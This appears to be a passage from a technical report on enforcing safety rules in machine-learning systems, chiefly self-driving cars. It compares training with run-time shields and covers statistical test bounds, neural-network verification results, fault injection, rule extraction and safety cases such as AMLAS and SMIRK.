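Training and run-time enforcement need not check a rule equally strictly. Marra and colleagues point out that training can often use an approximation that takes little computation, while certifying an output at run time may need far more. Grontas and colleagues trained a network with 50 rounds of projection and tested it with other numbers of rounds. More rounds reduced constraint violation and left suboptimality unchanged, but very few rounds made both worse.

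Developers can introduce the rule gradually during training. DiffSlack, the path planner by Wang and colleagues, learns with penalties first and switches on its projection layer later, because the layer works reliably only when the raw path is already close to a permitted one. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* suggests the opposite order: a shield protects early training, and developers gradually lift it as the model becomes safer. That suits a robot that learns in the real world, where early mistakes do damage. In a simulator, mistakes harm nobody, and Krasowski and colleagues note that a model may learn more about how its environment behaves by taking unsafe actions.

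Whichever order they choose, developers can reasonably penalise the model when the shield intervenes during training, test the finished model with the shield off, and then switch the shield back on for use. They should run that test in a simulator and count violations as well as completed tasks.

The evidence for combining training with run-time enforcement has an important gap. Hamilton and colleagues gave their models and shields complete information about the simulated system, so no shield failed to trigger because of a bad camera image. Their experiments show how training and enforcement interact when the system has correct information, but for a rule about pedestrians, getting that information is the harder part.

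### Eight criteria

The severity of a violation determines how low the residual violation rate has to be. If a rule applies a million times a year across a fleet of cars and the model breaks it once in a thousand cases, there will be 1,000 violations a year. A company might accept that for a rule about blocking driveways. If each violation could kill someone, training alone is very unlikely to be enough, and developers should look for a way to enforce the rule at run time.

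Whether they can enforce it depends on the answers to four questions:

- Can they state the rule exactly?
- Can the system detect the trigger at run time?
- Is there a safe fallback?
- Is there enough time to check and act?

If the rule is vague, a classifier can estimate compliance, but its errors become part of the residual violation rate. If the system often misses the trigger, improving detection should come before improving the shield. Without a safe fallback, a monitor can only raise an alarm or choose the least harmful action, so it matters more that the model rarely needs correcting.

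Checking time depends on the type of shield. Krasowski and colleagues note that masking has to check every available action. A model that sets two controls with 100 positions each would need 10,000 checks per decision. Replacing an unsafe action with a prepared fallback needs only one check. When a full check would take too long, Marra and colleagues suggest calculating bounds on the probability of a violation, certifying individual components, or limiting the guarantee to stated operating conditions.

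How often the trigger occurs in the data and how often the rule changes mainly affect the value of training. A common trigger gives the model many chances to learn the rule, so a shield will seldom have to act. If the trigger is rare, the developers will need extra recordings or simulation. If the rule will change before they next retrain the model, training on today's version may be wasted or may create extra work, as with the hospital's dose limit.

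The eighth criterion is whether the check can be independent of the model, for example by using its own sensor or a laboratory record, so that it does not repeat the model's mistakes.

### Four rules compared

The table applies the criteria to the pedestrian rule, a clinical override such as "if the tumour has a POLE mutation and is at an early stage, assign the low-risk group", a limit on the braking or steering the software may command, and a requirement to recognise rare objects on the road. The entries are judgements about typical systems, and a particular product may differ.

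| Criterion | Pedestrian rule | Clinical override | Actuator limit | Recognising rare objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Can be fatal | Wrong treatment | From wear to loss of control | Can be fatal |
| Exact statement | Yes, once "in the path" has a definition | Yes | Yes | No, only a performance target |
| Trigger detectable | Usually, by a learned component | Yes, if the test result is on record | Yes, from the command itself | No, detection is the task |
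| Frequency in the data | Low | Low to moderate | High | Very low |
| Safe fallback | Usually braking | Referral to a specialist | Usually the nearest permitted command | Sometimes slowing down |
| Time available | Under a second | Hours or days | Milliseconds | Seconds or less |
| How often it changes | Seldom | With new guidelines | With new hardware | As new objects appear |
| Independent check | Possible with another sensor | Possible from laboratory records | Easy | Only in part |
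| Choice | Both | Run time | Run time, with the same limit in training | Training, plus limits on use |

The pedestrian rule needs both training and a run-time shield because neither is enough alone. Training has to teach the model to detect people and slow down in time, since a shield that detects someone at the last moment may be unable to stop the car. The shield covers cases in which the model detects a person but still accelerates. If the shield has its own sensor, it can also protect some of the people the model misses. A delivery robot that never exceeds walking pace might need only an obstacle sensor, because it can stop within a short distance for anything solid.

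Teaching the model the clinical override rule adds little, because the rule determines the answer, the hospital has time to refer unclear cases, and the next guideline may change the rule's wording. It is more useful to train the component that extracts the mutation from the patient's records. EndoGov's results suggest that patients without a laboratory result should go to a specialist.

An actuator limit takes only a few lines of code, which engineers can place in the brake or steering unit, where no error in the learned model can affect it. Adding the limit to the training simulator also takes little work, and it prevents the model from planning on braking force that the car will not deliver. Engineers still have to check for conflicts with other rules. For example, a limit that protects the brakes from overheating should probably be overridden when a pedestrian is in the path.

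The requirement to recognise rare objects has no trigger that separate software could look up. Suppose a car meets a horse and rider on a country road. A radar or lidar check can brake for a large obstacle, and a monitor for unfamiliar images may slow the car, although it will miss a horse that resembles something in the training data. The operator can also keep the cars off roads where riders are common. None of these measures makes the car pass slowly and leave plenty of room in case the horse bolts. For that, the model has to recognise the horse, so the developers need recordings or good simulations of horses on roads.

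## Testing and proving that the rule is met

Once developers have decided where to put the pedestrian rule, they have to show that the car follows it. Their choice affects what they can show during development, because some checks are possible on a few lines of code but not on a camera network.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on trigger cases | An upper limit on the violation rate under the tested conditions | Any placement; the main option for perception |
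| Proof about a network | No violation for any input in a defined range | Rules trained into small networks with few inputs |
| Exhaustive check | The code matches the written rule for every combination of facts | Rule engines and other small monitors |
| Removing the rule or giving it false facts | What the rule contributes, and what happens when its facts are wrong | Run-time software; also training, if a second model is affordable |
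| Rules extracted from a network | An approximate description of what the network learned | Finding faults in trained models |

### Test sets built around the trigger

The National Academies observe that most evaluations of machine-learning models measure only accuracy on the task. If a pedestrian is in the path in one frame out of a thousand, a random sample of 10,000 frames contains about ten such frames, possibly all of the same person. Testers therefore have to deliberately collect cases that trigger the rule and report violations as a share of those cases. For this rule, each case should be one approach to one person.

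A test set would include:

- ordinary trigger cases, such as adults crossing in daylight at different distances and speeds
- boundary cases, such as a time to collision of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 seconds if the rule applies below 4 seconds
- cases on both sides of every exception, such as a vehicle that cut in 2.9 or 3.1 seconds ago under the German safe-distance rule
- lookalikes without the trigger, such as a person waiting on the pavement or a life-size poster

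The tests with objects that only look like pedestrians matter because a car that never moves would pass all the tests with real pedestrians. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers systems that their developers have tuned to pass the test. Such a detector may report a pedestrian in almost every image, so testers should publish the rate of needless braking alongside the rate of violations.

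Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as darkness and rain, can combine in 1,024 ways. Rueß and Burton describe coverage measures that require tests to include only the combinations within smaller groups of conditions, such as pairs. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, each with four possible combinations, and six well-chosen scenes can include all 180. However, those scenes may miss a fault that appears only when a child is present at night in rain. Rueß and Burton also consider it unclear how much confidence such coverage adds to a safety argument.

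Testers can also use software to search for scenes in which the car breaks the rule. This often finds faults quickly, but if it finds none, testers have no measure of how confident they can be that none exist.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the car completes n trigger cases without a violation. If its true violation rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

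(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Two hundred cases without a violation therefore support an upper limit of about 1.5 percent on the violation rate. The 201 error-free cases in EndoGov's audit support roughly the same limit for its rule layer. A claim of at most one violation in 10,000 needs about 30,000 cases without a violation.

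Showing with 99 percent confidence that a system fails in fewer than one in 10,000 cases takes about 46,000 test cases without a failure, which is 4.6 divided by the target failure rate. For 95 percent confidence, the 4.6 becomes 3, and about 30,000 cases are enough. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a consistent range of 10,000 to 100,000 cases. Assessors used the one-in-10,000 target for the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

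Some published numbers are much lower than those the formula above gives. To show 90 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence, the formula requires 22 runs, but *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* cites an argument that 14 may be enough. A system that fails one time in ten still has a 23 percent chance of passing 14 runs, so the smaller number must rest on additional assumptions, and an assessor should ask what they are.

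A single violation raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the one-in-10,000 claim then needs about 47,000 cases. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds, for road tests of automated vehicles, that one more failure greatly increases the number of tests required. If the developers repair the fault instead, they have a different system, which they need to test on new cases because they fitted the repair to the old ones.

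The count must also include every attempt. A car that violates the rule in 2 percent of cases has a 1.8 percent chance of completing 200 cases without a violation. If its developers run ten such sets, the chance that at least one is clean rises to 16 percent, and they could report only that one. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore recommends replacing the claim "passed N tests" with "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures".

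### When the cases are not independent

Thirty thousand images may come from only 300 approaches. If the camera tends to miss a person either throughout an approach or not at all, the effective n is close to 300 and the limit is 1 percent. Approaches on the same street or in the same simulator can also resemble one another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests* gives a theorem for checking how well a claimed confidence holds up if the tests may not be independent.

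The limit also applies only to the mix of cases tested. If ten of 200 clean cases involved a child at night, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26 percent for that group. Developers who care about the group need a separate target for it and enough cases to test it.

Collecting tens of thousands of independent cases is expensive, so it is tempting to count other evidence as well. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, combine testing with the probability that the software has no faults at all. Let f be that probability and r the failure rate if there is a fault. The chance of n cases without failure is

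f + (1 − f)(1 − r)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as n grows. Suppose reviewers are 90 percent confident that a rule engine is free of faults, and that a faulty one would fail in one case in 1,000. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the probability of a fault falls from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent. This reasoning suits a small rule engine, which can be free of faults, but not a pedestrian detector, which is certain to make some errors.

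For automated vehicles, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines road miles with prior confidence that the car has reached its safety target. That confidence can come from simulation or from verification of the safety subsystem. The paper suggests basing it on how often similar systems, approved in a similar way, later proved as safe as claimed. Few learned driving systems have a long enough record to estimate this, so developers should start with a cautious level of confidence.

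### A proof about a collision-avoidance network

Tests cover only the cases tried, whereas a proof can cover every input in a range. The standard example is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system for which researchers built a prototype from 45 small neural networks. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. It takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores each of five advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

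One safety property applies when another aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards this one. The advisory "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, must then not have the lowest score. The property has the same form as the pedestrian rule, "if P, then not A", except that P is a range for each of the five input numbers.

A verifier finds an input in that range that makes the network break the rule, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network on that input.

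The difficulty comes from the neurons. Each outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is either switched off or passes z on unchanged. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its score is their sum, and the rule requires a score below 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so a quick estimate gives an upper bound of 2, which proves nothing. The verifier then splits the problem:

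- If x is zero or positive, the second neuron is off and the score is x, which is at most 1.
- If x is negative, the first neuron is off and the score is −x, which is also at most 1.

The score is below 1.5 in both cases, so the rule holds for every x. But each split can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce about 10⁹⁰ cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the main obstacle.

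*Reluplex* (2017) made it practical to verify the ACAS Xu networks by postponing the splits. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the algorithm temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a neuron only when necessary. In many cases no split is needed. The original ACAS Xu checks still took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

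These networks are now an easy benchmark. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 tools on 186 combinations of a network and a property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. Three tools settled all 186, proving the property in 139 and refuting it in 47. Each refutation is a specific encounter in which a prototype network breaks the stated property. Developers of a real system would have to repair the network or enforce the property with separate software.

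Even the 139 proofs cover only the network's response to the numbers it receives, which a faulty sensor may get wrong.

### How far proofs reach in 2026

The competition included much larger networks. The table gives results for α,β-CROWN, the tool with the highest overall score. The time is the average allowed per question.

| Network | Questions | Time | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
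| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 18 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector | 72 | 5 min | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers trained for provability | 60 | 6 min | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The tool settled every verification query about VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But some of those queries allowed only a single pixel to change, and the size of the input range can affect how hard a query is as much as the size of the network does.

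The vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. The tool had to decide whether their answer stays the same if every pixel value changes by at most 1/255 of its range, and it still could not decide 77 cases. For several image benchmarks, the designers had removed the easiest cases, so these shares do not describe typical images.

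Training can make networks easier to verify, but the proofs still do not cover every input. One classifier trained for this purpose correctly classified 83.5 percent of ordinary images. For 66.0 percent of all images, a verifier could also prove that small pixel changes would not alter the correct answer.

The traffic-sign result is the least encouraging for driving. The test used three photographs for each of three networks and five sizes of pixel change, making 45 cases. No tool proved in any case that the sign would always be classified correctly, and α,β-CROWN found a misclassified variant in 36 of them.

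The National Academies concluded in 2025 that verification was orders of magnitude behind current perception models, and that existing methods could not scale to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, including large language models. The 2026 results show progress on the benchmarks but do not overturn that judgement. The sentence classifiers, for example, have only one hidden layer. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proofs do not cover that model.

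Another problem, besides size, is that no formula defines a pedestrian in pixels. The image questions therefore test whether small changes to a given photograph alter the network's answer. The National Academies point out that such changes seldom represent real shifts, such as a change in the weather. One alternative is to put a network that generates images in front of the network under test. In a competition benchmark of this kind, the first network generates a picture of a vehicle ahead at a chosen distance, and the second estimates that distance from the picture. α,β-CROWN proved the required property in eight of the 21 questions and refuted it in 12. The proofs cover every picture the first network can generate within the stated range, but real roads may look different.

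### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is software and can be wrong. The organisers can check a reported violation by running the network, but they have no comparable check for a reported proof. They normally discover a false proof only when another tool finds a valid violation.

Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT lost no points on this benchmark, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known violations and warn that it may not expose false proofs. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

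Rounding can make verification tools disagree. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 claims to check, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and refuted 16, while two other tools refuted 17. So α,β-CROWN proved at least one claim that another tool refuted, and neither lost points. The scoring rules allow this when a violation appears only within a tolerance of 0.0001, because programs round the network's arithmetic differently. Developers can avoid such disagreements by proving a slightly stricter property than they need. Rueß and Burton add that a proof about a mathematical model of the network may miss defects in the software that runs it.

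To support a safety claim, developers should run at least two unrelated verifiers and also test the installed program. The organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that other software can check.

### Checking a rule engine exhaustively

A rule engine that reads only a few facts is much simpler to check. Ten triggers that can each be true, false or unknown give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible inputs. At one millisecond each, a computer can try them all in about a minute and compare every result with the approved rules. The comparison should use a separately written version of those rules, since a copy of the engine would contain the same mistakes.

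A few test values are enough for a number if the code only compares it with fixed thresholds, which a reviewer can confirm by reading the code. Rules with a memory, such as the German stop-sign rule with its counter, take longer to check because they have more states. For a formula such as the safe distance, a solver can check whole ranges of values at once.

Ordinary software-coverage measures also work here. MC/DC, a measure used in aviation, requires tests to show that each condition can change the decision by itself. For the rule "brake if the time to collision is under 4 seconds, the component reports a pedestrian, and the input looks familiar", four tests are enough. One has all three conditions true, and each of the others makes a different condition false.

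None of this carries over to the perception component. A small colour image of 52 by 52 pixels contains 8,112 numbers. If each has 256 possible values, there are about 10¹⁹⁵⁰⁰ images. Even with unlimited time, testers would have no formula that gives the right answer for each. Rueß and Burton note that MC/DC could require a number of branches that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A simpler measure counts how many neurons the tests activate, but a single test can satisfy it.

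Developers can therefore prove that the brakes respond whenever the component reports a pedestrian, but they have to use tests to estimate how often it misses one.

### Removing the rule

A system can pass its tests for reasons other than the rule. If a car also passes every case with its shield switched off, the tests give no evidence that the shield works. Developers should run the same cases with the shield on and off and compare the results case by case.

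Suppose a car breaks the rule in 40 of 1,000 simulated approaches without the shield and in three with it. The net reduction is 37, but the shield may have prevented 38 violations, left two unchanged and caused a new one, perhaps by interrupting a manoeuvre that would have kept the car clear of the pedestrian. Engineers need to compare the individual cases to find and examine any violation the shield caused.

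For a rule taught through training, the comparison requires a second model trained without that rule. Training involves chance, so developers need several models of each kind, as in Hamilton and colleagues' docking experiments.

### Injecting faults

Testers can deliberately alter the trigger signal to see what happens when the shield receives wrong information, a method called fault injection. They can delete a detection, delay it, freeze the measured distance or report a pedestrian who is not there. In the earlier Simplex example, the car stopped 30 centimetres short of the pedestrian, but it would hit them if the distance reading arrived one control cycle (a tenth of a second) late.

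Fault injection also helps estimate the residual violation rate, (1 − s)q + sm. Testers can delete detections to measure how often a missed pedestrian leads to a violation (q), without waiting for natural misses. To measure how often the shield fails after a correct detection (m), they can replace the model's command with "accelerate" whenever a pedestrian is in the path. A well-trained model might propose this only once in 1,000 approaches, so testing the shield 30,000 times without fault injection would take 30 million approaches.

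Suppose the component misses 1 percent of pedestrians, 90 percent of deleted detections lead to a violation, and the shield handles all 30,000 injected commands correctly. The residual violation rate is then about 0.9 percent. Any undetected weakness in the shield adds at most about 0.01 percentage points, so testing the shield further would be a poor use of time.

The estimate of q can be too low because natural misses are more common in darkness and rain, when the model's other cues are also weaker. Testers should delete detections under those conditions too.

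### Logging interventions

A log of every intervention shows how the rule works outside planned tests. Each entry should contain the facts the shield received, the command the model proposed, the rule that applied, the command the shield issued and the software version, so that reviewers can decide which interventions were justified. A rising intervention rate may mean a model update has made the driving worse, or the cars have moved to busier streets. A rate of zero may mean the model has learned the rule, or the shield's sensor has failed.

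The log does not contain the pedestrians the shield missed, so reviewers have to look for them in a sample of recordings in which the shield did nothing, preferably with a different sensor as reference. Rueß and Burton point out that run-time monitoring, unlike testing and formal verification, needs no special adaptation to learned components. Monitoring can therefore continue when developers retrain the model, whereas most test results apply only to the version tested.

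### Extracting rules as evidence

Researchers have also proposed extracting if-then rules from a trained network and giving them to assessors as safety evidence, because people can read the rules. In one common method, software collects the network's outputs for many inputs, fits a decision tree to them and turns each path through the tree into a rule.

The rules describe the tree, which only imitates the network. *CORTEX* (2025) defines fidelity as the share of samples on which the extracted rules and the network agree. In *ReasonX* (2026), a tree agreed with an XGBoost model on 92.1 percent of held-out test cases. A deeper tree would agree more often, but its rules would be more complex and harder to review.

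Fidelity has the same weakness as average accuracy. If a network brakes in one frame out of 1,000, the rule "always accelerate" has a fidelity of 99.9 percent. The tree may also contain a perfect pedestrian rule that the network breaks in a few rare scenes. Developers would have to measure agreement on trigger cases, and the 3/n limit then applies to the extracted rules too.

Explanations of single decisions can be even less reliable as rules. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tested LIME, a popular method that approximates a model's behaviour near one case. LIME's explanations, used as rules on three lending datasets, had false-positive rates of 3.3 to 19.8 percent. Explanations taken from the model's own rules had no false positives, but that model was itself a set of rules.

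A simpler model can closely match a network and still do the task less well. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear model imitated a network that predicted medical insurance costs, with a similarity score of 0.92, but it predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a stricter standard. An extracted rule must match the model's outputs and accuracy, and must still match after the researchers disable the parts of the model that the rule does not mention. This excludes rules that match the model only because of parts they leave out.

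A verifier can also test whether the network always follows an extracted rule. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) classifies types of rule by how computationally hard they are to check. A successful check proves that the network always follows the rule, but checking is subject to the limits of size and speed described above. Without such a proof, extracted rules are mainly useful for debugging. For example, if a rule reads "brake if there is a person and a zebra crossing", developers know to test the network on people crossing elsewhere. The National Academies describe explanations as "data debuggers" and note that using them takes a lot of labour.

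### The wrong rule and the wrong conditions

All these methods assume that the rule itself is right. If the rule defines "in the path" as "in the car's lane", a child running towards the lane from between parked cars does not trigger it. The test set will contain no such child, the engine will pass the exhaustive check even though it does nothing in this case, and a proof will not cover the case. Testers can catch some of these mistakes by counting collisions and near misses in every scenario, whether or not a rule applied. They can also ask people who did not write the rule to design some of the scenarios.

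The results also depend on the conditions of use. Suppose a car breaks the rule in 0.01 percent of daytime trigger cases and 1 percent of those at night. If 5 percent of the test cases are at night, the overall rate is 0.06 percent. If an operator runs the cars mainly in the evening and the share of night cases rises to 30 percent, the overall rate is 0.31 percent, about five times as high, although the car has not changed. If developers report the two rates separately, the operator can recalculate the overall rate.

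Recalculation is impossible for conditions that nobody tested. One of the traffic-sign networks in the competition recognised 96.5 percent of German signs but only 88.2 percent of Belgian and 81.5 percent of Chinese signs, even though its developers had removed sign types that do not occur in Germany. Testing it on more German signs would not have revealed the drop.

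## The safety case for a rule

A safety case records what the developers claim about a rule, the conditions under which they claim it, and the results that support each claim. The conditions must be stated because a test on German signs, for example, supports a claim only about German roads. An assessor uses the safety case to decide whether the developers have handled the rule adequately.

### Claims, evidence, arguments and assumptions

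A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the monitor blocks acceleration whenever its sensor reports a pedestrian in the path". Evidence is a recorded result that is relevant to the claim, here the log of an exhaustive test. The argument is the reason the evidence is enough, here that the test tried every combination of inputs and used the same code as the cars. An assumption is something the argument relies on but does not support, for example that the sensor's supplier has described its output correctly. If an assumption is false, the claim may be false too, even if the test was done correctly.

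Engineers split a large claim into smaller ones until a test, a proof or a review can settle each one. Many draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate shapes for claims, reasoning steps, evidence, context and assumptions. The diagram makes unsupported claims easy to spot, but an expert still has to judge whether the evidence is good.

### The six stages of AMLAS

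SMIRK's developers took their accuracy target from AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring learned components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a camera component that detects stop signs.

| Stage | What it adds to the record | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements on the component; descriptions of the system and its surroundings | Detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres; report a false one in under 1% of frames; locate signs to within 1.2 metres |
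| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness, with reasons | A mean average precision of at least 0.90, in every listed level of rain, fog, glare and so on |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate data sets and a log of their origin | German photographs without the signs that Britain does not use; synthetic images to make up for too little heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | A log of design choices; results on internal test data | Reasons for the choice of network; the trade-off between missed and false signs |
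| 5. Verification | Results on data the developers never used, and any proofs | Extra images that combine fog with low light; the fog level at which the component fails |
| 6. Deployment | Assumptions about hardware and use, integration tests, a monitoring plan | A repeat of the tests after a smaller software library has rounded the network's numbers |

The choice between training and run-time enforcement already matters in the scoping stage. Hawkins and colleagues note that if a component without machine learning provides redundancy, the designers may be able to set less demanding requirements for the learned component. For the pedestrian rule, a simple obstacle sensor that can stop the car would lower the detection rate the camera has to reach.

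The 1 percent figure in the example is less strict than it looks. At ten frames a second, a false detection in 1 percent of frames means one every ten seconds on average, so the safety case also has to cover the software that decides how many frames must agree before the car brakes.

The safety case's weakest step is replacing three separate limits with one score. That score, mean average precision, combines missed signs, false signs and the position of the box drawn around each sign. A detector that finds 92 percent of the signs and never reports a false one would score about 0.92, which meets the target but fails the 95 percent requirement. Paterson and colleagues say developers must show that a passing score means all three limits are met, but they sketch the calculation only for position. Testing each limit separately is simpler and easier for an assessor to follow.

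The requirement that the data be complete is also demanding. The example lists six conditions with three or four levels each, making 1,728 combinations, and requires images of every combination that can occur.

In the last stage, software monitors whether the component still meets its requirements during use, and people check whether those requirements are still the right ones. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that correctly classified tissue as cancerous but marked too little of it. Nobody had listed this hazard during design, so the developers returned to the hazard analysis when it was discovered in use.

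AMLAS mainly covers components that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. Paterson and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work, so a developer who teaches the rule through rewards has to adapt the method. They also list open questions, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements. AMLAS does not cover the safety of the whole car, so they recommend combining it with system-level guidance.

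### What SMIRK's safety case contains

Borg and colleagues published a complete AMLAS case for SMIRK, together with its code and data. The case consists of 34 documents, even though SMIRK's task is easy. The simulated car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, without other traffic, and meets at most one pedestrian.

The simulator produced 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The team used different human figures for training, internal testing and final verification. Engineers from a company that had not built the model ran the final tests on about 209,000 images.

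SMIRK's learned component has a detection network, which finds pedestrians, and an anomaly check, which rejects images unlike the training data. Both read the same camera image. The check can remove a false detection, but it can't add a pedestrian that the network missed.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
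| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone reported too many false pedestrians, creating a risk of braking for pedestrians who aren't there. The anomaly check solved this but made the other hazard, missing real pedestrians, worse. Misses within 50 metres rose almost eighteenfold, from 165 to 2,927 images.

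The last row of the table shows that SMIRK failed one of its written requirements, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it met them all. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 percent of sequences, but they measured 2.3 percent and compared it with a limit of 3 percent. An assessor would have to ask which limit the hazard analysis supports and who approved the other.

In the published counts, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses caused by the check were images of a construction worker, and only 13 were images of the woman. No construction worker appeared in the training data, so the check probably treated his clothes as unfamiliar. If the three human figures in the verification data appeared about equally often within 50 metres, SMIRK missed the construction worker in about 9 percent of his images at that range, above the 7 percent limit that it met on average. SMIRK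 also permanently ignores any object the check rejects, so one wrong rejection can prevent it from braking for that object during the rest of the approach.

The team tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions was covered. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres ahead, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. In the other, braking cut the speed from 40 to 11 km/h before impact. Both count as passes because the requirement is to start braking when a collision is imminent. The tests therefore support the claim that SMIRK brakes when it should, but not the broader claim that it does not hit people.

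SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes, but 13 scenarios are only enough to put an upper limit of about 21 percent on the rate of ghost braking. The team also ran randomised repeats, but these resemble the original scenarios too closely to lower that limit much.

Borg and colleagues admit several gaps. Cones and cubes are poor substitutes for the variety of things a real camera sees. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature. The anomaly check was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off within 10 metres. Pedestrians partly outside the picture were also hard to detect, and with the check on, SMIRK missed them in 22 percent of images. The companies involved feared liability, so the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. A product's safety case would have to include that record, because an assessor needs to know who is responsible for each approval.

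### Two arguments for the pedestrian rule

Suppose a company wants to claim that, on the streets where it operates, its car accelerates with a pedestrian in its path in at most one in 10,000 approaches.

If the rule is only trained in, the safety argument has only four claims. Experts approved the rule, and the training data cover the situations on those streets. The finished model broke the rule in none of 30,000 independent approaches, and those approaches resemble the ones the car will meet in service.

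An argument for run-time enforcement has more steps, but several of them are easier to check. It must show that experts approved the same rule, that the monitor's sensor reports pedestrians early enough, that the monitor blocks acceleration whenever the sensor reports a pedestrian, and that the block takes effect in time. It must also show that holding back is safer than accelerating and that the learned model cannot disable the monitor.

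| Evidence | Rule trained in | Rule enforced at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rule | Hazard analysis, approved wording and formula | The same |
| Data coverage | Training and test approaches in every listed condition | Test approaches for the sensor in every listed condition |
| Violation bound | 30,000 clean approaches with the finished model | A residual rate calculated from missed detections and monitor failures |
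| Trigger detection | Part of the violation test; separate miss rates help to explain failures | Share of approaches in which the sensor reports the person in time |
| Monitor correctness | No monitor | Exhaustive test of the rule code; tests with injected "accelerate" commands |
| Timing | Slowest response of the model on the car's own computer | Slowest time from sensor reading to blocked command |
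| Safe fallback | No separate fallback | Tests of holding back and braking, including on wet roads and with traffic behind |
| Independence | Test team and test data separate from training | The same, plus how often model and monitor miss the same person |

The weakest claim for the trained rule is that the tests resemble real use. Nobody can find the rule in the model's parameters and work out what it will do elsewhere, so the safety case depends on the sample of approaches tested. If the company ran its tests in summer, they provide little evidence of how the car will respond to people in dark coats on a wet November evening. The claim can also become false without any change to the car, for instance when a new school opens on one of the streets.

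The weakest claim in the safety case for run-time enforcement is that the sensor detects the pedestrian. If the sensor misses 0.2 percent of pedestrians and the model accelerates in all those cases, the violation rate is one in 500, which is twenty times the limit. The construction worker example from SMIRK shows how such misses can be concentrated in one group of people.

Evidence about training can strengthen the run-time case. If the model holds back on its own in 95 percent of the approaches the sensor misses, the rate falls to one in 10,000. But this part of the case depends on the trained model, so it needs to be checked again after every retraining.

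### Standards and regulators

Some industries have required safety cases for a long time. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) names the railway standard EN 50129 and the car standard ISO 26262 among the documents that require one. Newer documents deal specifically with machine learning, and the table describes them as they stood in 2025. Several were still drafts or under revision, so developers need to check for a newer text before relying on one.

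| Document | Position in 2025 | Monitors, learned components and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems | 2010 edition, under revision | Sets failure-rate targets by safety level; advises against AI for correcting faults at all but the lowest level; lists separate monitors among its recommended techniques |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report from 2024, without binding requirements | Sorts AI by its role in the system and by how far existing safety methods apply; describes supervision that keeps a learned component within safe limits |
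| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft | Intended to turn the ideas of TR 5469 into requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles | Published in 2024 | Covers data, training, testing, the assurance argument and monitoring in use |
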